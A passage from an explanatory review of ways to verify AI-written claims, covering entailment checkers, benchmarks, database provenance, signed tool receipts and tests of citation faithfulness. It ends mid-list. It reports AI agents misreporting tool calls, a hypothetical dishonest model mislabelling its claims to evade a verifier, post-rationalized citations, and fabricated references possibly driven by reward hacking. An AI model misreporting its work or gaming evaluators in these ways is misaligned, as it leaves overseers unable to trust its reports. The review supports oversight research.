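A search for shared words could miss the door log's row for the entry, because the row contains "114" and "21:02" but neither "Rao" nor "nine." Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, combine word matching with a measure of similar meaning and keep the five best sentences. When they tuned this on scientific abstracts, the five included at least one relevant sentence for 94% of the claims. One relevant row isn't enough to check the claim about Rao's badge, because the checker needs both the door log and the staff list.

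An entailment model then estimates the probability that a passage entails a statement, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The one in this study processes one sentence at a time. Rao's name isn't in the log row, and the staff list has no record of anyone entering, so the model should rate each row neutral. A language model given both rows together can connect them through the number 114 and pass the statement, provided that *B* includes the premise that the records are accurate. On 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, the entailment model scored 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen3 8B, a small language model given all five sentences at once, scored 0.79.

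Some of that gap probably comes from how the study combined the entailment model's verdicts. It leaves out the neutral probabilities and calculates

*P*(support) = *S*(entail) / (*S*(entail) + *S*(contradict))

where each *S* is the sum of that probability over the five sentences, weighted by relevance. A claim counts as supported if the result is at least 0.52 and as contradicted if it is 0.48 or less, which leaves only a sliver in between for "not enough evidence." If every retrieved row came out 95% neutral, 4% entailing and 1% contradicting, the formula would give 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, and the rule would report support that the model had hardly found at all. "Not enough evidence" was the right answer for half of the test claims, but none of the claims used to choose the threshold had that label.

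The splitting step can also change the meaning. If the splitter shortens the first statement to "Rao got into the lab shortly after nine," a strict checker will reject it and wrongly penalize the original sentence, which was sound. Wrongly approving a sentence is more dangerous. If the account said, "Only Rao's badge entered the lab that evening," and the splitter dropped "only," the door log would support what remains, so the checker would approve a sentence that the three records don't establish.

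Hobbs and Hinson partly guard against this by having models judge the whole statement as well as its parts. In their results, splitting helped on summaries of long news articles, where their system caught 33 of 57 unsupported statements, compared with 21 for one of its component models reading each summary whole. In eight of the cases that only the full system got right, reading sentence by sentence had isolated a single wrong detail. But splitting hurt on statements from Wikipedia, where the system accepted only 71% of those the source supported, while the component model accepted 88%. Many of the system's mistakes there came from rejecting fair paraphrases or insisting on trivial details.

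Combining the verdicts into one score can hide a serious error. Under the *WinSyn* formula, an answer with nine supported statements and one unsupported one scores 0.9, even if the unsupported one gives the dose of a drug, so a reviewer also needs to see which statement failed.

### What the benchmark scores measure

The best-known test for these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets with human labels. Its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, describes the task as deciding whether a given text logically supports a statement. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported statements that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported statements that it rejects. Guessing scores 50. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported 79.5 for their own system, level with the best on the leaderboard. That is only about four points higher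 than GPT-4, a model from 2023, which scored 75.3 according to *ThinknCheck* (2026).

A single score hides how often a checker passes unsupported statements. This error matters most for oversight, since people are unlikely to look again at a statement that a checker has approved. Hobbs and Hinson's system passed nearly 23% of the unsupported statements. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a model that returns only a verdict and a probability. Their balanced accuracy on 495 statements was almost the same, at 73.8 and 73.3, but GPT-6 Astra passed 14.1% of the unsupported statements and Jev passed 23.2%. Checking a thousand statements cost $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra and about five cents with Jev.

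The human labels may be lowering the checkers' scores. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people pass a summary when most of it is right, even though the usual definition requires every sentence to be right. They had five models judge summaries sentence by sentence. On two of four collections, the human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the strict rule, whichever model did the judging. On the other two, this held for three of the five models. They then checked sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed. Depending on the collection, between 50% and 89% of those sentences were unsupported. Some of the summaries come from LLM-AggreFact, where a checker would lose points for catching such a sentence.

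The statements in the benchmark also test a narrow range of reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, explain its verdicts on 30,400 of them. They kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the human label and sorted the reasoning into six types. Direct matching, in which the model found a passage that plainly stated or contradicted the claim, was by far the most common. Combining information from several places was much rarer overall, and step-by-step checking made up at most about 0.9% of cases in any dataset.

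The exact shares are doubtful because the paper counts 27,988 instances of direct matching, more than the number of traces, and because dropping the statements that GPT-4o-mini got wrong probably removed many of the harder ones. Still, the finding fits the results of individual checkers. Roughly half of the cases in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, required combining information, and the six leaderboard systems with the highest averages score only 64 to 68 on it. The set has just 57 unsupported statements, so other explanations are possible. According to *ThinknCheck*, MiniCheck-7B scores 77.4 on LLM-AggreFact but 50.0, no better than guessing, on a set of claims about scientific research.

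A high score on LLM-AggreFact is therefore decent evidence that a checker can confirm "Badge 114 entered at 21:02." It is weaker evidence that the checker can verify the 38-minute figure, which depends on several rows, and weaker still that it would block the claim "Rao was in the lab."

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reporting separate scores for direct and inferential statements. Its ordinary false claims contain one prominent error, such as a wrong number. In its harder false claims, the prominent details are correct, and a reader has to combine parts of the evidence to find the error. A harder false claim about the badge file would be "Badge 114 entered at 21:02 and stayed for over an hour." The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model rejected, first for ordinary claims and then for harder ones.

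| Model | Clinical trial text | Scientific tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 / 88.7 | 93.0 / 91.0 | 92.5 / 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 / 86.2 | 92.5 / 89.5 | 94.8 / 83.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 / 73.9 | 89.0 / 74.0 | 87.3 / 60.6 |

GPT-5.4 succeeded partly by being generally strict, accepting only 80.2% of the true claims about clinical trials and 55.9% of those about charts. Telling Gemini 3.0 Flash to list the parts of each claim and check every one made it stricter too, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Listing the relevant facts for the models didn't reliably help either. The models improved when the researchers also explained how the facts fitted together, which suggests that they had trouble combining facts rather than finding them.

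All of the harder claims are false on the evidence provided, so a checker can reject them without any outside premise. The drop of up to 27 points therefore occurs entirely on claims that a careful reader could settle from the file. A reviewer who has time to recheck only some of the statements a checker has approved would do better to choose those that draw on several passages.

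## Recording where each statement came from

To check that Rao's badge was in the lab for 38 minutes, a reviewer first has to find the right row in both the door log and the staff list. The reviewer could skip that search if the AI system had recorded which rows it used. Database researchers worked out how to keep such records long before language models were widely used. Their records are exact because a database query, a request written in a formal language, follows fixed rules that a program can trace.

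### Where, why and how

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) describes three kinds of provenance for a query's result. Where-provenance identifies the cell from which the query copied a value. Why-provenance identifies each set of records that is enough to produce the result, called a witness. How-provenance also shows how the query combined the records.

Suppose a query matches the door log with the staff list by badge number and returns one row containing Rao, 114, 21:02, 21:40 and 38 minutes. "Rao" comes from the name column of the staff list and "21:02" from the entry column of the door log. The 38 has no where-provenance because the query calculated it instead of copying it. The 114 is in both records, so its where-provenance depends on which column the query's author selected, even though the result is the same either way. Cheney and colleagues give a similar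 example with a travel agency whose name appears in two tables. ProvSQL's *Where-Provenance*, a documentation page for an add-on to the PostgreSQL database, warns that tracing where-provenance slows every query, and the feature is off by default.

The row has one witness, made up of the door-log record and the staff-list record. A plain list of contributing records would give the same information here. But if a second staff list also assigned badge 114 to Rao, the plain list would contain three records, and a reader couldn't tell whether the result needed all of them. Why-provenance would give two witnesses, each pairing the door-log record with the record from one of the staff lists.

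Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, show how a list of contributing records can mislead. In their example, two query results have the same contributing records, A and B, but the query can produce the first result from A alone and the second from B alone. If someone stops trusting A, only the second result can still be produced from records they trust, and the lists don't show this difference.

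### A formula for each result

Green and colleagues' solution is to give each record a variable and each result a polynomial. Where the query needs two records together, it multiplies their variables, and where either record would do, it adds them. Let *x*₁ be the door-log record of the visit and *x*₂ the staff-list record. The row about Rao's badge then has the polynomial

*x*₁ · *x*₂

If the second staff list is *x*₃, the polynomial becomes

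*x*₁ · (*x*₂ + *x*₃) = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃

Each term on the right is a witness. Polynomials can also contain powers, which why-provenance leaves out. For example, a query that uses the same record twice can produce *x*₁².

Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, explain how to withdraw a record by setting its variable to 0. If the first staff list turns out to be years out of date, *x*₂ becomes 0. If that is the only list in the file, the polynomial becomes *x*₁ · 0 = 0, and the statement loses its support. With both lists, it becomes *x*₁ · (0 + *x*₃) = *x*₁*x*₃, and the statement is still supported. Withdrawing the door log gives 0 however many staff lists there are. Nobody has to run the query again, and a program could find every statement in a long report that depended on a bad record. A result of 0 means the file no longer supports the statement,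 but the statement could still be true, since Rao's badge may well have been in the lab.

The same polynomial can answer other questions if we change what its variables and operations mean. For access control, Amsterdamer and colleagues replace each variable with a security level, read multiplication as "take the higher level" and read addition as "take the lower." If the door log is confidential, the first staff list secret and the second public, the statement is confidential, because a reader can derive it from the log and the public list. But this rule never gives a result a higher level than its most sensitive input, so it would miss the compilations of individually harmless items that officials may classify under Executive Order 13526.

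The sum *x*₂ + *x*₃ can also look like more corroboration than it is. If someone copied the second staff list from the first, it will repeat the first list's errors, and withdrawing *x*₂ should remove *x*₃ as well. The polynomial treats the two lists as independent unless somebody has recorded the copying.

Totals need an extension of the method. In an example from Amsterdamer and colleagues, a department has three employees with salaries of 20, 10 and 15. The total depends on which records remain, and storing every possible total would take seven rows for three employees and exponentially more for a large table. They store the calculation instead, as

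*p*₁ ⊗ 20 + *p*₂ ⊗ 10 + *p*₃ ⊗ 15

where each *p* is an employee's record and ⊗ attaches it to the salary. Setting *p*₃ to 0 removes the 15 and leaves a total of 30.

Statements about absence are harder to trace. "Only Rao's badge entered the lab that evening" depends on there being no rows for other badges, and a polynomial built from the rows that do exist has no variable for a missing one. Amsterdamer and colleagues proposed a way to handle difference, the operation that finds records in one table but not in another, and expected others to improve on it. According to *Data Flow Control* (2026), researchers still have no universally accepted formulation for difference, recursion, or calculations over a moving window of rows. An investigator would have to check a claim such as "the two contractors were never in the building together" by hand, or rely on one of several competing methods.

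"Rao was in the lab" also depends on the premise that Rao was carrying the badge, so its polynomial should not be *x*₁*x*₂ either. Green and colleagues use variables only for records, but a reviewer could add a variable *p* for the premise and write *x*₁*x*₂*p*. If camera footage showed a colleague with Rao's badge, *p* would become 0 and the statement would lose its support. A variable with no source would clearly mark a new inference. A database can derive the polynomial from the query, but an AI system that writes prose has no query. The polynomial is therefore harder to get, because someone has to notice that the statement needs *p*.

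### Entities, activities and agents

Most AI systems work outside a single database, by searching, opening files and passing text to a model. The best-known general format for recording such work is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. According to Dublin Core, a metadata organization, W3C published PROV in April 2013 as twelve documents, four of them full standards.

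W3C's *PROV-DM* sets out the format's data model, which has three main elements: entities, activities and agents. The documentation of prov, a software library for writing these records, gives a file or a dataset as examples of an entity, and running a program or editing a document as examples of an activity. An agent is a person, organization or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened. Named relations connect these elements. A record of the badge file might contain the following:

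- The investigator and the AI system are agents responsible for the run that began at 10:15.
- The run *used* the door log, the staff list and the inventory.
- The account of the missing laptop *was generated by* the run.
- The second staff list *was derived from* the first.

The last entry would solve the problem of the copied staff list. PROV also lets users choose the level of detail, so each statement in the account could be an entity with its own sources. But even then, "Rao's badge was in the lab for 38 minutes" and "Rao was in the lab" could have identical records, because the same run produced both from the same two files and "was derived from" is accurate for both.

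### Linking claims to evidence

Rasheed and colleagues cite this gap to argue for a different kind of record. They say that timestamped logs don't show why a source supports a claim, and that rerunning the system doesn't help, because the model may make different choices the second time. Some practitioners consider these logs enough, since they are cheap and easy to collect.

They propose that a deep research system build a graph as it works, with excerpts from sources at one end, claims at the other and reasoning steps in between. Each step has a label such as deduction, induction or synthesis, and each link has one such as "supports" or "contradicts." Supporting links also have a strength between 0 and 1. The graph should let an independent reviewer verify a claim without repeating the experiments and with far less effort than producing it took, and four measures test whether it does.

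| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources, divided by all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Pairs of a claim and a cited source in which the source entails the claim, divided by all such pairs |
| Contradiction transparency | Contradictions between sources that the system reports, divided by all contradictions between them |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, over a sample of claims |

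In their example, a system draws three claims from four sources to answer whether retrieval makes long answers more accurate. Adding explicit reasoning steps raises coverage from 0.33 to 1.0, soundness from 0.25 to 1.0, and contradiction transparency from 0 to 1.0. These figures come from a constructed example rather than a test of a working system, so they illustrate the measures but are not evidence that the graph helps anyone.

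The soundness measure is flawed because it tests each cited source separately. In the badge file, neither the door log nor the staff list entails the 38 minutes by itself, so a correct statement with two correct citations would score 0 out of 2. One repair, drawn from the database polynomials, is to test each witness as a whole. The term *x*₁*x*₂ means that the two records support the statement only together, so a checker should read them together.

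Contradiction transparency requires a count of all the contradictions among the sources, including those the system missed, so someone else has to find them first. For audit effort, Rasheed and colleagues suggest an automatic substitute that counts the steps and sources behind a claim. This would probably underestimate the work for the claims that are hardest to check. "Rao was in the lab" follows in a few steps from two records, but verifying it means looking for camera footage.

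The proposal also leaves open how much to trust the reasoning steps. If the model writes its own account of those steps, it can misreport them, just as it can misreport a source.

### Receipts that the model cannot forge

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system that keeps part of the record outside the model's control. It is for AI agents that use tools, such as an email search or a web browser. An agent might report three emails from Alice when there were five, or report a search that never took place. The model only requests a tool. A separate program, the runtime, runs it and can therefore keep an independent record of what happened.

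For a search of the door log, the process would go as follows:

1. The model asks the runtime to search the log for badge 114, and the runtime runs the search.
2. The runtime calculates a hash of the search terms and another of the raw result. A hash is a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, since even a tiny change to the text produces a different one.
3. It writes a receipt with an identification number, the tool's name, both hashes, the time, the number of results and key facts from them, such as the badge number and the two door times.
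4. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
5. The model gets the search result and the receipt's number. It writes its answer and tags each claim with a receipt number and a category, such as direct tool output or inference.
6. A verification program looks up each receipt, checks its signature and compares it with the claim.

The check in the last step depends on the claim's category. For a claim tagged as direct output, such as "Badge 114 entered at 21:02," the program compares the numbers and facts with those in the receipt. For a claim that a search found nothing, it checks that the number of results was zero. For a claim from an outside source, it checks that the agent fetched a page from that source. For an inference, it checks only that the cited premises exist. "Rao took the laptop" would pass if the model tagged it as an inference and cited the door log,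 and the user would see it labelled as an inference. Basu acknowledges that the system doesn't test whether the reasoning is valid.

The signature prevents the model from inventing a search. But the signature formula in the paper covers only the identification number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It omits the number of results and the extracted facts, although according to the text, changing the number would invalidate the signature. Anyone who could edit the stored receipts could apparently alter those fields unnoticed, unless the raw result survived for comparison with its hash. Because the same key is used to make and check signatures, an outside auditor who could verify the receipts could also forge them, so they are better evidence for the system's operator than for a court.

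Zero-knowledge proofs, the alternative in the paper's title, are cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output. Basu objects that they take minutes per query, while checking receipts adds under 15 milliseconds. Basu also objects that a model can run correctly and still produce a false claim.

To test the system, Basu inserted six kinds of errors into correct answers, 200 of each kind, across four languages. The receipts caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. They caught 82.3% of inferences presented as fact, such as reporting that Alice is worried about a deadline as if it were stated in an email. The system raised false alarms on 4% of 600 answers with no inserted errors.

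These figures need some caution. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for its six equally common kinds of error average about 87%. Basu describes the check for invented tool calls as deterministic, yet it missed 5.8% of them, which is puzzling. Basu also acknowledges that the inserted errors may be easier to catch than the ones models make on their own.

The two main rates also depend on different evidence. The runtime can detect an invented tool call without the model's help, because the call has no valid receipt. But a receipt contains only what the tool returned, so it can't show that "Rao was in the lab" is an inference, and the program has to rely on the model's own tag. If the model tags the sentence as direct output, the program roughly compares it with the facts in the receipt, and Basu notes that a consistently dishonest model could tag every claim this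 way. Even cooperative models sometimes omitted the tags. About 92% of answers from Claude and 85% from open-weight models, which anyone can download, included any tags. The system treats answers without them as having no evidence.

### Training a model to label its evidence

If oversight depends on a model's own labels, one option is to train it to label better. Wei and colleagues did this in *GenProve*, using the labels quotation, compression and inference. The model must follow each sentence with a tag listing every supporting source sentence by document number, sentence number and label.

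The training examples came from an existing collection of questions with long answers and source documents. GPT-4o proposed the tags, and three annotators removed badly formed ones. Three experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and whether the labels were right. Wei and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to imitate 12,540 of the answers, including the tags. The model then wrote several answers to each of another 5,256 questions, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

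The score, or reward, is

*R* = *αR*<sub>sim</sub> + *βR*<sub>prov</sub>

where *α* and *β* set the balance between its two parts. *R*<sub>sim</sub> measures the wording. It pairs each sentence the model wrote with the most similar sentence in the expert-checked answer and measures their overlap, giving 0 if even the best match is too different. *R*<sub>prov</sub> measures the tags. It takes each sentence of the checked answer, finds the model's closest sentence and compares the two sets of tags. An entry counts as correct only if the document, the sentence and the label all match. Precision is the share of the model's entries that are correct, recall is the share of the required entries that the model produced, and the two combine into

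F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the checked answer supports the 38 minutes with two entries, the door-log row and the staff-list row, both labelled as inference. If the model cites both but labels the staff-list row as a quotation, precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.5. If it omits that row, precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is about 0.67. So the reward penalizes a wrong label more than a missing source, although a reviewer would probably consider the missing source the worse error.

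On held-out questions, the trained model's F1 for tags was 51.2 out of 100, against 32.5 for Qwen3-8B before training and 44.6 for the best of the other 13 models. Most of the gain came from imitation, which reached 50.5 on its own. When Wei and colleagues removed *R*<sub>sim</sub> from the reward, F1 for tags rose to 60.3 but the answers got much worse. Tagging well and answering well are evidently separate skills, and training for one can damage the other.

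Three experts also rated the models' tags from 0 to 5 on 200 questions, separately for each label.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |

A language model acting as judge gave GenProve 4.43 for quotation, 2.45 for compression and 1.40 for inference. The labels rank in the same order in both sets of ratings, and the inference label matters most to a reviewer looking for claims that need outside evidence.

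The low scores may exaggerate how badly the models did. A model that never used a label present in the checked answer got 0 for that label, even if it had found the right source sentence and called it a compression. Zhu and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about the same labels, so some of these zeros may reflect labeling conventions that GenProve learned from thousands of examples but the other models were given only in a prompt. The models compared are also no longer the latest.

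The reward doesn't test whether the model relied on the source it cites or whether it left out evidence. Wei and colleagues warn that an answer can have correct tags throughout and still omit a source that contradicts it. Contradiction transparency would measure this failure.

### Pointing to a place on the page

Evidence in scientific papers is often in a table or chart, which has no sentences to number. For *VisProve*, Wei and colleagues gave a model whole papers as page images and had it answer questions about them. The model also had to identify its evidence by page and section, draw a box around the region, and apply one of the same three labels. The dataset has 3,941 questions, and its documents average about 18 pages. The evidence for an answer is usually on just one page.

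Wei and colleagues first trained a model to produce answers and evidence together by imitation. They then added two components that run while the model writes. The first estimates where on the pages the evidence is and reads the image there. The second estimates whether the model is quoting the evidence, compressing it or drawing an inference from it. Both estimates slightly adjust the model's internal state before it generates the next word. The table compares the results with and without these components, on a scale from 0 to 100.

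| What has to be right | Imitation only | VisProve |
|---|---|---|
| Page | 75.00 | 75.73 |
| Section | 45.99 | 53.24 |
| Page, section, region and label | 3.52 | 5.48 |

The added components helped mostly with the finer detail, but 5.48 is still very low. The boxes seem to be the main problem. Among answers with exactly the right pages, VisProve scored 9.68 for finding the right regions and 9.22 when the label had to be right too, so it rarely mislabelled a region it had found. Most regions in the dataset are quotations, though, so a model could label them well by nearly always choosing "quotation".

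In one of the paper's examples, the model read a chart correctly but cited the text beside it. A reviewer who followed that citation would find nothing to confirm the answer and might reject it, or notice the chart and check the answer there. At this level of accuracy, the page number helps narrow the search, but the reviewer still has to look over the rest of the page.

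## Whether a citation shows what the answer was based on

Readers tend to take a citation as a sign that the sentence came from the cited page. For that to be true, the page must exist, it must support the sentence (citation correctness), and the system must have relied on it when writing the sentence (citation faithfulness). A reviewer can open the link to check that the page exists and read the page to check that it supports the sentence, but neither step shows whether the system relied on it.

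### The capital of Germany

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), explain the difference with a question that most language models can answer from training. A model says that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites two documents. One states that Berlin is the capital, and the other only praises its nightlife. The nightlife citation is incorrect. The other is correct, but the reader can't tell from the text how the model arrived at it. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and then found a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

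Their definition is causal. Let *A* be the set of documents that the system retrieved, *s* a statement it wrote, and *a* the document it cites for *s*. The citation is faithful if

- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

This makes correctness part of faithfulness. Keeping the two separate is useful because a system can also rely on a document and misread it, such as by taking Rao's exit time from the wrong row of the door log. The citation would then be incorrect, but a reviewer could follow it straight to the source of the mistake.

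Some systems write the answer first, then run a separate search for pages to cite. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, even when the model read other documents before answering, because the later search has no connection to what the model used. A model that writes its citations along with the answer may cite faithfully, but nothing guarantees it.

### Moving a citation with four words

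Researchers can't tell from the finished text whether the model relied on the documents it cites, so they change the documents and run the model again. If they alter the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its answer or get the answer from somewhere else. If they add irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

Wallat and colleagues used irrelevant additions to test Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their version works as follows:

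1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences and add them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in place.
4. A program finds the new sentence that best matches the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

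In one case the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original experiment lacked. They measured how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words, and subtracted:

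effect = *P*(cites passage | words planted) − *P*(cites passage | no words planted)

For a retrieved passage that the model had ignored, the control rate is zero, because deleting the four planted words restores the original input. When the researchers brought in a passage from a different question, the model cited it only 0.2% of the time without the planted words. The control mattered most for passages that the model already cited for another sentence. Without planting, the model cited 100% of these somewhere in its answer, because the researchers had selected passages that it cited. The 79% to 90% rate after planting is therefore not by itself evidence of unfaithfulness.

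With ignored passages, the citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, three question sets based on Wikipedia. The pooled rate is 12.9%, closer to one in eight, though Khan and Bhuyan summarize the results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. On RAGTruth, which uses other web pages, the rate was 2.9%, so no single figure describes the model in general.

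Wallat and colleagues had found much higher rates for Command R+, at 57% for relevant passages it had not cited and 12% for random ones. They counted only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the higher figure, stating that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalized, which is a broad generalization from one version of a test on one model.

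Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None of them cited more faithfully than the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch moved their citations about as often as it did, and R-Search moved them slightly more often, though the difference was clear only on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%). The study could have missed an improvement of less than about seven percentage points. It also gave every model fixed passages, so the agents couldn't search as they had learned to. Still, the result makes sense, because an agent earned the full reward for a correct answer even if it cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words.

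They acknowledge that citing the cartoon could be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions, since the planted words are in the passage and the model was told to answer only from the passages. They have not checked the flagged cases by hand. A moved citation also doesn't prove that the original one was unfaithful, since the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article about him. A model that always answered from memory and then carefully cited the best page would pass the test. "One in seven" therefore measures how easily citations move, which is only indirect evidence of how many are unfaithful.

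### Taking documents away and looking inside the model

Removing a document tests reliance more directly. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives a score for document *d* and claim *c*:

score = Pr(*c* | *d* present) − Pr(*c* | *d* removed)

A score near zero means the system would have made the claim without the document, but it doesn't prove the system ignored the document. A model that read "Berlin" on a page could still answer "Berlin" from memory after the tester removed the page. When two sources agree, like the two staff lists, each scores near zero by itself, so the tester would also have to remove both together.

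*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to a search agent answering 1,000 questions. The researchers deleted one document the agent had read, replayed the rest of the run, and checked whether the answer got worse, the next search found less of the needed evidence, or the agent took more turns. Across 23,322 observations, these effects had almost no correlation (−0.026) with a standard measure of how useful each document looked by itself. A document can matter because it supplies a name to search for next, even though the final report may have no reason to cite it.

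Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that determining whether a citation is faithful requires examining the model's internal workings. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the same questions with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of its internal state from one run into the other and measured how this changed its tendency to add a citation. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", copying the state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The state at the answer was not among those with the largest effect. Whether the model adds a citation may therefore depend partly on the same name appearing in the question and the document, through a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer. Larger models may work differently, and the experiment used short factual questions.

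Asking the model where its answer came from has some promise. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) had four open-weight models answer a question with a document present, then asked each whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document between the answer and the follow-up question never changed the reply. Replacing the internal state stored during the question and answer with the state from another run made the reply match that run every time. So the models were using a trace of the earlier computation rather than rereading the document. But the trace might record only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. The experiment also kept only runs in which the model first gave the expected reply, so it can't show how often such replies are accurate.

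### Pages that never existed

Invented references are easier to count. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses from ten commercial systems. A program requested each address and, if the request failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. A failed address counted as a real page that had gone offline if it had a saved copy, and as invented if it didn't. Between 5% and 18% of each system's addresses didn't work, and between 3% and 13% appeared to be invented.

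The two deep research systems invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. The 10.7% mostly reflects Google's system, which supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research addresses and invented 13.3% of those it supplied. OpenAI's system invented 3.5%, less than most of the ordinary search models. The method wrongly counts a real page as invented if the page is offline and missing from the archive, so the rates may not be the lower bounds the paper describes.

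Checking links before delivering an answer can remove most of the broken ones. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and tested them on 435 expert questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't determine whether 10% to 20% of links worked, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated requests. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

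An academic reference can have a working link and still be false. In *Paper Pilot* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to write text with citations, including on topics for which it had no sources. It invented 34 of its 135 distinct citations, and 27 of those attached false authors or dates to the number of a real preprint. A program that only checked whether the number existed would pass all 27. Under *Paper Pilot*'s own controlled writing process, the models invented none of 168 citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the possibility that models invent references partly because of how developers train them, and not just because they lack the right one, since a fake reference looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't check.

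Many fabricated references end up in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examines 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 fabricated citations appeared in 2025. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a study in *The Lancet* found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) discusses at least 53 papers with fabricated citations at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, where three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

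### Real pages that don't support the sentence

A citation can lead to a real page that has nothing to do with the subject. *BizSage* (2026) audited literature surveys written by AI research systems. One system invented only five citations, but about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields.

More often, the page is on the right topic but doesn't support the sentence. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a research agent with web search and ran it with 14 models on 130 questions. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A model judged relevance and support, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements on support to calibrate it. The table shows five of the 11 commercial models, including the ones whose citations supported their sentences most and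 least often.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicked a link and glanced at the page would usually think the citation supported the claim, and would often be wrong. This problem got worse as the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150. The share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they combine many pages.

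The models in the table are no longer the latest, but newer ones still misdescribe sources. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, received the relevant papers and had to say whether anyone had already studied a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a supplied paper was a near match for the question. The sample is small, and the true error rate could be from 38% to 100%. When the systems checked their own claims, they caught 21 of the 26 errors but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct claims.

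### One report, four scores

Published accuracy figures differ partly because the systems and questions differ, but the scoring rules matter too. Suppose a report contains ten statements that need a citation:

- Six have their own citation. The cited page supports five of them, and the page for the sixth is behind a paywall.
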